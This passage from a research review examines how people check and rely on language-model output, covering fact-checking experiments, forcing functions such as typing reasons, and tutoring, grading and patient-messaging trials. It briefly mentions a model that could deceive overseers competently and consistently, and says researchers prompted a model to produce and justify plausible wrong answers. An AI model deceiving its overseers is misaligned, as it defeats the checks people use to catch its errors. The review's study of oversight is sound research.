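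### The benefit fades with practice

Jain's team left the hard sentences to people who had the evidence and took a majority vote. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without the evidence. But many of the people with the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of people working alone on the hard sentences from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above what the earlier group had achieved with evidence. Evidence no longer produced a detectable gain, and the full output, with the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Help that suits a beginner can therefore become useless or harmful within a few rounds of the same work, and a one-session experiment would miss the change.

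### Source passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared evidence and explanations in a task closer to office work. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers that a model had taken from three articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, one saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and one saw an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B (2025).

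| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. The last two rows follow from the two above them. With $r$ and $d$ again standing for the shares of right answers kept and wrong ones rejected,

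$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7r + 0.3d$$

$$\text{acceptance} = 0.7r + 0.3(1-d)$$

Solving these for the explanation group gives an $r$ of 0.98 and a $d$ of 0.40. This group accepted nearly everything, including more than half of the wrong answers. People with passages caught twice as many errors but also rejected about one right answer in six. Three passages may not contain everything needed to confirm a list or a summary, and on such answers people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations.

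The model's ordinary answers on these articles were all correct, so Irons and colleagues had to instruct it to generate plausible wrong ones. They also instructed it to justify whatever answer it received, but some of its explanations for wrong answers pointed out the error. People checking the ordinary answers could only have introduced errors, and those with passages would have introduced the most.

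The best form of help therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, explanations would give higher accuracy than passages when fewer than about 26% of the answers were wrong, and higher accuracy than the whole article when fewer than about 18% were wrong. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an employee who rejects a correct answer loses a few minutes rechecking it, while one who accepts a wrong answer may promise a refund the shop doesn't owe. If accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, passages can be the better choice even when the model is rarely wrong.

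### Two likely answers, or several smaller questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of this work with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (2025), and a wider range of questions. It combined nine existing tests of knowledge, fact-checking, reading and deception detection. On the 952 questions in the final analysis, the model scored 68.9% and a majority vote among people scored 49.9%.

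Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, or about four questions, when people decided the answers the model was least certain about. The model was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence scores did not reliably identify those questions.

The researchers then tried two forms of help on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, left the ones where its confidence was lowest for the person to answer, and combined all the answers into a final one.

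| | Accuracy on 122 hard questions |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 28.4% |
| Person with the model's top two answers | 38.3% |
| Person answering some of the smaller questions | 26.3% |
| Model alone | 37.7% |

The top two answers helped people a good deal, but their 0.6-point lead over the model amounts to two of the 366 answers, so it isn't evidence of complementarity. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On the rest, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. They also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

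Showing people two likely answers therefore seems to work differently from showing them opposing arguments, as in Recchia's experiment. Recchia's questions had only two possible answers, so one of the arguments always supported the right answer. Many of Xu's questions had more than two, so both of the model's candidates could be wrong.

Splitting questions helped on some tests, including QuALITY, although the researchers had only 11 to 20 hard questions from each. It failed completely on the 17 questions that asked people to judge whether an AI or a person was being deceptive. In some cases, the model wrote sub-questions about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, in the kettle example, if the model divides "What do we owe this customer?" into questions about the delivery date, the price and the lid,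 the employee could answer them all correctly without being asked what her colleague promised.

### Decisions compared with creating content

Most of these experiments fit the broader pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% range 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with this baseline, they tended to do worse when making decisions and better when creating content. They also did better when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse when the AI was better.

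The overall loss depends on which years are included. Recchia and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis found no clear effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023. An article by MIT Sloan, the business school where the research was done, lists creation tasks involving generative AI among those where people and AI are most likely to do well together.

A plausible reason for the difference between decisions and content is that a person who disagrees with a model about a yes-or-no question has to choose one of the two answers, and gains nothing from the model if she chooses the wrong one. A writer can instead keep the good parts of a model's draft, delete the bad parts and add facts it left out, which may be how people in Fu's experiment improved on GPT-3's drafts.

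Experiments on the two kinds of task also measure success differently. In experiments on decisions, researchers count every wrong answer, but readers who rate a text can miss its false claims, as they could in Fu's experiment. Some of the apparent advantage in creating content could come from uncounted mistakes. A reply about a refund involves both kinds of task, so the employee and the model could produce a better-written email that contains the wrong decision.

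### Which conclusions stronger models have overtaken

Bowman's result no longer shows that a person can improve on the best available model by talking to it. GPT-5-mini, a small model, scored 80.6% on its own on a set of difficult QuALITY questions. Bowman's participants scored 76.8% with their model's help on a general sample, although they had only five minutes per story. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5-mini.

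The strategy of answering what one knows and accepting the model's answer otherwise also loses most of its value as models improve. If people know a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $m$ of all questions, the strategy improves on the model by

$$k(1-m)$$

With the earlier $k$ of 0.43, the gain is about 18 points for a model that is right 57.2% of the time, but only about 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. People get even that small gain only if they recognise exactly which answers they know. Changing one right answer to a wrong one in every 50 questions would cancel nearly all of it.

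Looking for contradictions is probably becoming less useful too. It led to many of the corrections in Recchia's first experiment, where GPT-3.5 often gave different answers to the same question. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail with a model that gives the same wrong answer every time or deceives people competently.

The share of work that people should check themselves will probably shrink too. Jain's team found 280 sentences on which people beat a fact-checker built from a 2024 model, and people would probably beat a better fact-checker on fewer. In Xu's experiment, people's majority vote beat GPT-5-mini on only one test, which was about spotting hidden motives in conversations. The majority vote scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one question in 60.

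Over-reliance on a model's conclusions has persisted across GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-mini, in tasks that ranged from translating Lojban to checking facts about wildlife. Better models will be wrong less often, but people may also check them less, for the reasons given earlier. None of these experiments tested that directly, because participants encountered mistakes regularly. A test with a current model would need an error rate of perhaps 1 in 100, and thousands of answers for people to check.

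## Experiments that make people decide before they accept

Designers can get people to consider a model's text more carefully, without changing the text, by adding a step before they accept it. For example, if a draft refuses a customer a refund for a kettle, the program could require the employee to type a reason for the refusal before sending the draft. Such a step is worth adding only if it stops more bad text than good.

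### From hospital checklists to AI advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain that wrong diagnoses often come from biased reasoning rather than from a lack of knowledge, so a doctor who stops to think may already know enough to avoid the mistake. They cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases in advance.

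Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on AI advice by showing 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. Some worked alone, and some immediately saw a simulated AI's recommendations with explanations. The rest saw the same recommendations only after pressing a button, choosing their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

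The three forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing functions may be least helpful to people who are not inclined to check.

### Giving a reason for each decision

The meal task had right answers and a simulated adviser, whereas *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a forcing function on writing, during a data science class at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for settling a debate about teaching with data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) then generated eight suggestions for revising each proposal, and the student chose which ones the model should carry out.

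The researchers designed four of the eight suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted what the results would mean, and the last proposed burying the hypothesis under a long background section. The researchers checked a tenth of the output and found that 147 of 152 suggestions were as intended.

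The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and write a reason, and 65 to do the same without giving a reason. Another 66 got the suggestions as a batch, as in many commercial tools, and first chose whether to accept all, some or none. Five students did not finish.

| | Decide and give a reason | Decide only | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 64 | 65 | 62 |
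| Sound suggestions accepted | 86% | 81% | Not usable |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 41% | 65% | Not usable |
| Students who accepted all eight | 16% | 31% | 32% |

(A software error stopped students in the batch group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion.)

Giving reasons cut students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points and did not detectably reduce their acceptance of sound ones. Students who gave reasons made the right decision on an average of 5.8 of the eight suggestions, compared with 4.6 for students who only decided.

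Splitting the batch into eight separate decisions seems to have made very little difference, since almost the same share of students accepted everything. Every student saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, but it did not prevent blanket acceptance. Written reminders had no reliable effect in Skitka's cockpit experiments either.

Students often rejected bad advice without finding out what was wrong with it. Only 14 of those who turned down the made-up theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it. One asked why they would "propose evidence that goes against" their own side. A student who reasons this way might well accept an invented theory that supports the hypothesis.

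The experiment doesn't show why giving reasons helped. Students may have thought harder or spent longer reading. Being asked for a reason may also have made them suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone would have lowered the acceptance of sound suggestions too. That makes blanket distrust a less likely explanation, but suspicious students may also read more carefully and reject only the bad suggestions. The researchers propose adding a group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the suggestions, to test whether the extra time alone was enough.

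Nobody assessed the revised proposals, so it is also unknown whether better decisions produced better texts.

### Questioning the model's plan

A draft can be wrong because of a decision the model made before writing it. Some programs therefore show the model's plan as a list of steps. For the kettle email, the plan might be to apologise, apply the returns policy and offer a refund. If the employee considers what this plan takes for granted, she may realise it assumes nobody has promised the customer anything else.

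Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of getting people to examine such plans. They gave 214 people in the UK and US five plans, each with a matching draft, all generated in advance by OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). The plans were for a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, an argumentative essay, a set of meeting minutes and a news summary. The researchers put a wrong step in the plan for the reviews, left a necessary step out of the plan for the minutes, and added irrelevant steps to the plan for the summary. Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

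After reading a plan and its draft, one group had to pick at least one step and identify the model's assumptions. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers used this feedback to measure over-reliance on the three faulty pieces and under-reliance on the two error-free ones.

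Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that considered what might change. The reported effect size implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points between these groups, if the overall rate was between 20% and 80%. But neither group differed reliably from the control group, and a designer deciding whether to add the step needs that comparison. Under-reliance was highest in the control group and lowest in the assumptions group, but none of the differences between groups were reliable.

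Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions was the most effective exercise, but the evidence is shaky, partly because dropout may have skewed the comparison. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, yet the assumptions group ended with 45 people and the control group with 60. If the least patient people gave up on the assumption questions, those who remained would have been more careful readers on average.

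The paper also contains conflicting results. In an appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group. The appendix may count mistakes as successes, which would also explain why tasks with planted errors look easier than the others there but harder in the main analysis. Reversing the coding would give accuracies of 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group, which would support the paper's conclusion. Until the researchers settle this, the experiment justifies testing assumption questions again, but not adopting them.

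### A second click before the answer

An interface can also put the extra step before the person sees the model's answer. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions in four subjects. Participants could consult a 2022 version of GPT-3.5, and all of them had to click a button to see its answer.

In one group, some people then had to click a second button to see the model's prediction, but only in subjects where they had beaten the model in a five-question quiz. A message beside the button gave both scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction. The researchers had deliberately lowered the model's accuracy in two subjects. It was right about 30% of the time in foreign policy and mathematics, 60% in computer science and 90% in biology.

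People in this group looked at the model's answers less often in all four subjects, and their accuracy did not change reliably. The drop in biology was unexpected, because nobody had beaten the model in that subject, so nobody saw the second button. People may have trusted the model less in general after learning that it was poor at mathematics. Both groups scored 67% in biology, well below the model's 90%, so they would probably have done better if they had consulted it more.

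The second button came with a comparison of scores, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the click from the effect of the comparison. The comparison was also unreliable. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 37% chance of getting at least two of five quiz questions right, which was enough to "beat" a model that is right 30% of the time. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the quiz gave only a rough estimate of what people knew.

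### Showing writers the model's values

A gentler approach is to tell writers something about the model while leaving its suggestions as easy to accept as before. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 149 people in India and the US each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested ways to complete their sentences. Before writing, three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how much importance it gave to family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart by repeatedly asking GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values.

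Two of these groups first answered the same questions about their own values, and one of them then saw their answers next to the AI's. Only the group that saw the AI's values without first thinking about their own relied on it significantly less, although the researchers had expected the side-by-side comparison to reduce reliance most. The model supplied 24% of this group's text, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. This group's texts were also less similar to one another.

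Reminding writers of their own values therefore did not strengthen the effect and may have weakened it. Even the one significant result is uncertain, because the researchers treated each person's two texts as independent. If the model's shares of the two texts correlate at 0.5, the p-value rises to about 0.02, just above the threshold of 0.0167 that the researchers set to correct for running several tests.

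It is also unclear whether relying less on the model was an improvement, because nobody had classified the suggestions as good or bad, and most of them had nothing to do with the values in the chart. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings about bias did not stop writers' opinions from shifting. The result here differs, but this experiment measured only writers' use of the model's words, and someone can use fewer of those words and still adopt the opinions in its suggestions.

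### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows the model's influence as the person writes. The writer pastes in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the document show how closely the draft matches it in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment.

The idea came from an experiment in which 47 people wrote an analysis of a short story and retold its ending, with AI help on one of the two tasks. For the analysis, the help was a complete answer. Analyses by people who saw this answer were closer to it in wording and structure than analyses by people who hadn't seen it. For the retelling, the help was an outline, which had no reliable effect on wording or structure. These results are consistent with drafts influencing writing more than hints do, but the difference between the tasks could also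 explain them.

Only four students tried the editor itself, thinking aloud as they wrote, and the test had no control group. One student tried to make the bars go down. Another looked at them and decided, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." Such a display may therefore lead people to borrow more if they had overestimated how much they borrow.

The bars also measure resemblance rather than quality. A display that rewards low similarity could lead the employee to spend time on synonyms when she should be working on the returns policy.

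### Making the writer build the text

A more radical approach removes the option of accepting a whole draft. Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose interfaces that generate text only as fast as the writer makes choices. In their first prototype, the writer asks for a revision and then composes the model's answer herself, by tapping one of a few short continuations or typing something else. The second highlights words she might want to change and shows an alternative when she points at one. She has to make the edit herself, so the alternative is close to a hint.

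Arnold and Kim suggest measuring such designs by an "amplification ratio", the amount of information in the text that comes out divided by the amount the person puts in. Someone who approves or rejects a 100-word draft supplies at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If she builds the same text from two-word phrases, with three options each time, she makes 50 choices. Each is worth up to

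$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

which makes about 79 bits in all. But a person who always taps the first option supplies no information, however many times she taps.

This is a design proposal, tested so far only through informal use by the researchers and a few others. They found both prototypes useful for trimming and clarifying sentences but not for larger revisions, and they acknowledge that people could still tap through the options without thinking. Choosing may also be slow, since Fu's participants saved hardly any time with sentence suggestions, and phrase suggestions would require several times as many choices.

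### What the extra step costs

Time is the easiest drawback to estimate. Among students in Tao's experiment who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. The extra time, nearly three minutes, prevented each student from accepting about one flawed suggestion on average.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, though, far more than a current model would normally produce. If only one in 20 were flawed and students behaved the same way, eight suggestions would contain an average of 0.4 flawed ones, and giving reasons would prevent about 0.1 flawed suggestions from being accepted. Students would then spend about half an hour writing reasons for each flawed suggestion they avoided. This might be worthwhile if the suggestion would have led the employee to make a mistaken promise that takes an hour to sort out, but not if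 it was merely a clumsy phrase.

A small loss of good advice would also matter more with a better model. Tao's results are compatible with a drop of about four percentage points in the acceptance of sound suggestions, even though the observed change was a rise. If $f$ is the share of suggestions that are flawed, a four-point drop would cancel the benefit when

$$0.24f = 0.04(1-f)$$

which gives an $f$ of about 14%. Below that, the students would reject more additional good suggestions than bad ones. Accepting a bad suggestion may do more harm than rejecting a good one, so the step could still be worthwhile, but a much larger experiment would be needed to measure a loss this small.

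Annoyance is harder to predict. Ghosh's participants did not report a higher overall workload with any of the exercises. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, although the combination did not reliably reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one called the assumption questions "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if questions interrupted their thinking. A company that kept the version its customers liked best could easily keep one that does not reduce over-reliance.

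People can also comply without thinking. Ten of Tao's 64 students accepted all eight suggestions even though they had to justify each one, and their justifications were usually very short. Other students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". They were right to reject them, but their reasons give no sign that they had checked anything. A manager who reads the employee's reasons for approving drafts would also struggle to tell whether the employee had checked them, especially since the employee could get a language model to write the reasons.

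More specific questions might make it harder to give empty answers. Tao and colleagues recommend telling students which aspects of a suggestion to evaluate and what evidence to look for. In the kettle email, "What have we already promised this customer?" would be harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Why do you approve this draft?" But questions can't give students knowledge they lack. Students who recognised the invented theory often drew on what they already knew about learning, so the requirement may widen the gap between well-prepared students and the rest.

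### Whether the effect lasts

None of these experiments from 2024 to 2026 shows a lasting effect, because each measured people's behaviour within a single session. Tao and colleagues suggest that repeated practice could turn evaluation into a habit, but it could equally teach people which stock phrases get them past the form. The robotics course at EPFL gives some reason to doubt that a habit would develop, since the differences in how students wrote prompts disappeared once they no longer had to use the form.

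A course could test this over a term. Half the students would justify their decisions about suggestions every week for six weeks, and the other half would only accept or reject. In the seventh week, nobody would have to give reasons. If the first group still accepted fewer flawed suggestions, they would have learned something that lasts beyond the requirement. The weekly results would also show whether the benefit shrinks during the first six weeks, which matters more to an employer who intends to keep the requirement.

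## Trials in tutoring, teaching and medicine

In most of the experiments so far, people did tasks that researchers had invented, and nobody depended on the result. Tutors, teaching assistants and doctors have also used language models to write to real students and patients, for weeks or months at a time. These writers often have information about the reader that the model lacks, and they have other work to do.

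### Tutors who ask for suggestions

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) added a button to the chat program that a US company's tutors use to teach mathematics. When a tutor pressed it, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated three possible replies to the student, each using a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor could use a reply, edit it, ask for another or ignore all three. Many of these ready-made suggestions would reach the student as hints.

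The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the button. Their results cover 388 tutors with it and 395 without it, who taught 1,013 children in 4,136 sessions over seven weeks in spring 2024. To move on from each lesson, the child had to pass a short test without the tutor's help. Children passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the button and in 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't.

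Tutors pressed the button in only 29% of the sessions in which they could. If merely having it changed nothing in the other sessions, the whole gain came from that 29%, and the gain there was

$$\frac{0.04}{0.29} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points, which matches the researchers' own estimate. That figure may be too high. A tutor who had picked up a good question from the button could ask it again without pressing, and tutors with the button had also received training in how to use it.

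Children taught by the lowest-rated tutors gained most, passing in 65% of sessions instead of 56%, and the effect was smaller for higher-rated tutors. In the advertising experiment described earlier, comments from a model likewise helped non-experts catch up with experts. Tutors with the button had about 10% higher odds of asking a child to explain their reasoning in any given message, and about 10% lower odds of sending generic praise. Some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for the age group and had to simplify them.

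Wang and colleagues had planned to use end-of-year mathematics scores as their main measure, but children changed tutors too often for that, and the scores showed no significant effect. The researchers calculate that 30 sessions a year with the button would add 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 passed tests. In earlier data, each passed test was associated with a year-end score 0.02 standard deviations higher, so the expected gain is 0.024 standard deviations. Confirming an effect that small would take about 16,000 students. The true effect may be even smaller, because children who pass more tests also differ in other ways that raise their scores.

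### Tutors who approve every draft

With Tutor CoPilot, tutors wrote their own messages unless they asked for help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching, drafted every message to students in chats on Eedi's mathematics platform. A tutor had to approve, edit or replace each draft before the student saw it.

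The trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Students received help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. For 91 of them, the platform displayed a pre-written message about the likely misunderstanding. The other 74 chatted with one of 17 tutors, all experienced teachers. The platform chose at random whether the tutor wrote alone or supervised LearnLM, so most tutors did both on the same day.

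Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they changed a draft, the median change was 59 characters. They changed the pace of the conversation in 44.3% of edits, improved clarity in 33.6% and adjusted the tone in 19.5%. Edits to the pace usually let a student move on after a right answer when LearnLM had drafted another "why" question. One tutor described the typical student's response as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because its prompt contained nothing about earlier chats.

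| Share of students answering correctly | Pre-written message | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later try in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because it covers new problems that students faced without help. Students who had been helped by LearnLM with a tutor did better than those who had a tutor alone by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The interval includes zero, but the LearnLM team put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%.

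The interval may also be too narrow. The 704 answers came from at most 74 students, or nearly ten each, but the analysis, as the paper describes it, treats them as independent after adjusting for how well each student did before the trial. On the other hand, three of the five tutors the team interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's questions. If they applied what they learned when tutoring alone, the trial understates LearnLM's effect.

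No group used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial can't show what the supervision added. The tutors' edits may have kept frustrated students from giving up. They may have made no difference to learning, or reduced it by letting students leave before they had explained an answer. The team had good reasons not to leave 13-year-olds alone with an untested model, but the trial doesn't show that the tutors were unnecessary, however few drafts they changed.

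The reported error rate may be too low. After the trial, tutors reviewed the edits and found nothing harmful and five factual errors. One draft gave 2 instead of 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another had the word "triangle" in Chinese characters. The paper divides the five errors by all 3,617 drafts to get a rate of 0.1%, but it describes the review as covering only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. The count may therefore leave out errors in the 2,691 drafts that went out unchanged.

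Checking the unchanged drafts for errors would take little work. If other teachers read 300 of them, chosen at random, and found no errors, the true error rate among all the unchanged drafts would very probably be below 3/300, or 1%. Even below that rate, up to 27 errors could have reached students.

When asked to name LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of tutors chose the ability to support several students at once. The trial could not measure this benefit properly because tutors switched back and forth between the two kinds of chat. Handling several chats at once would make tutoring cheaper, but it also divides the tutor's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people monitor a machine least well when their attention is divided.

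### Feedback on students' essays

Teaching assistants who comment on essays have more time than a tutor in a live chat. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested the tool FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 assistants on an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The students wrote two essays, and for each they submitted a draft, received comments from an assistant and handed in a revision. Half of the assistants, chosen at random with their classes, had FeedbackWriter for the first essay, and the others had it for the second.

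For each item in the marking scheme, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and wrote a comment. When a student discussed only how a tax affects consumers, for example, the comment began "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" A comment from an earlier year appeared beside it. The box for the assistant's own comment stayed empty until the assistant inserted one of these two comments or typed in the box. Lu and colleagues chose this design to discourage over-reliance. No comment is filled in by default, but an assistant who has read the model's comment may still be influenced by it.

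In a real course, students who received comments written with FeedbackWriter handed in revisions that were better by 0.50 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 70th percentile. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's help with feedback can improve the finished text.

Part of the gain may have come from the layout. Assistants without FeedbackWriter had the same marking scheme and the same past comments, but in a separate spreadsheet. In an earlier study for the project, assistants complained about having to move between three or four browser tabs, so putting everything on one screen may have helped even without the model. The gain was also larger when assistants inserted more of the model's critical comments. The extra comments may not have caused this, because an essay with many gaps gets more comments and also has more room to improve.

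Better revisions did not lead to detectably better scores on a test of the same economics given after each essay. The test was optional, and in both rounds a smaller share of the students with AI-assisted comments took it (71% against 78%, then 84% against 91%), though Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in participation. If weaker students were the ones who skipped it, the comparison would have favored the AI-assisted group, which still did no better.

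### Comments that nobody has to write

The Michigan assistants had to comment on every essay, but in many courses comments are optional, and a draft may affect whether a student gets one at all. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in a machine learning course at Princeton with 11 assistants and 88 students. After an assistant graded an answer, a browser extension showed either a draft comment or nothing, at random.

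Drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points and made comments about 40 characters longer. Students rated the comments equally useful with and without drafts, but experts generally preferred those written with drafts because they were more specific. In interviews, assistants described the drafts as starting points that helped them phrase something they already had in mind.

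The drafts did not save time. Assistants spent 10.55 seconds more per answer at the feedback stage when they had one. Dividing this by the rise in comments gives

$$\frac{10.55}{0.108} \approx 98 \text{ seconds}$$

of extra work for each extra comment, including time spent reading drafts that went unused. That may be a good bargain for the students. An employer who introduced the tool to reduce assistants' hours would have been disappointed, while one who wanted students to hear more from their assistants would have been pleased.

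The effect persisted during the term, but as the weeks went by, assistants used fewer drafts and wrote fewer comments, whether or not they had help with a particular answer. A draft makes a comment easier to start, but it doesn't give a busy assistant a new reason to write one.

### Help that students have to seek out

Students can ignore a model's comments, just as assistants can ignore its drafts. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting AI comments to 13,037 students, who had written 51,296 study resources on 70 courses. One group only received the comments. Another could also discuss them with an AI. The third had to select suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss the selected ones with the AI.

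The estimated probability that students took up the comments was 14.1% in the first group, 0.1% in the second and 26.2% in the third. Students therefore almost never used optional help, even though they had just received comments they could have asked about. The third group also submitted better work and felt more confident in assessing it.

The exact figures should be treated with caution because the groups were successive cohorts of students, and other changes between terms could explain some of the differences. It is also hard to see why offering a conversation would cut uptake from 14.1% to 0.1%. The three designs gave students different things to do with a comment, so the measure may have counted different actions in each. The gap between 14.1% and 26.2% is easier to believe and fits the results on forcing functions, in which people looked more closely when the interface made them respond.

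### Why doctors leave most drafts unused

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a website or app. Since 2023, some have had a language model draft a reply to each message for the doctor to use or ignore. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed about ten months of computer logs from 75 health professionals in New York. The professionals started from the draft only 19.4% of the time.

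Other hospitals have reported similar figures. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, most of them simulations. Where doctors and nurses had drafts in their real inboxes, typical rates of use were 12% to 20%. At one site, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 studies of patient messaging, 35 of them about AI-drafted replies, and also found low use and an almost universal need for editing.

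One reason is that the drafts appear whether or not anyone wants them. In New York, 80% of the messages that got a draft never received a reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests that these unneeded drafts take up staff's attention and make them less inclined to look at drafts. Doctors also preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff were more open to warm ones, so a single style could not suit both.

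Many drafts also lack what the doctor knows. In one example from a study at a Dutch hospital, a patient who had recently had norovirus was about to send in a stool sample. The model's draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor expressed sympathy, recommended four weeks, named the test and explained what would happen if the result was high. The doctor kept little of the draft because the important part of the reply was the plan. Staff in Hu's review complained about drafts with an unsuitable tone, irrelevant content or mistakes, and some doctors thought the drafts recommended appointments too readily.

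Better instructions to the model help only somewhat. In New York, changes to the prompt raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. At another hospital in Hu's review, new prompts reduced the number of drafts doctors marked as bad but did not increase the number they used. Guo and colleagues report that drafts improved when the model could read the doctor's most recent assessment and plan, the kind of information the norovirus draft lacked.

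These drafts came mostly from GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, but the problem persists. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI replies with doctors' real ones, using 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the researchers. Because the study compared texts, it is weaker evidence about time than a record of doctors at work would be.

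### Whether drafts save doctors time

In New York, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch. The 24-second difference saves little time overall because so few replies involve a draft. About 20 of every 100 messages get a reply, and if staff use a draft for 19.4% of those, they use about four drafts and save around 93 seconds in total. Spending one second glancing at each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that saving.

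The Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), shows how doctors spent their time when replying to patients. It followed 100 doctors at the University Medical Center in Groningen for 16 weeks in 2024. The doctors sent 919 messages and opened the draft for 58% of them, but in most of those cases they discarded nearly all of its text. The times in the table are medians, so they do not add up exactly.

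| | Started blank | Opened draft, kept under 10% | Opened draft, kept 10% or more |
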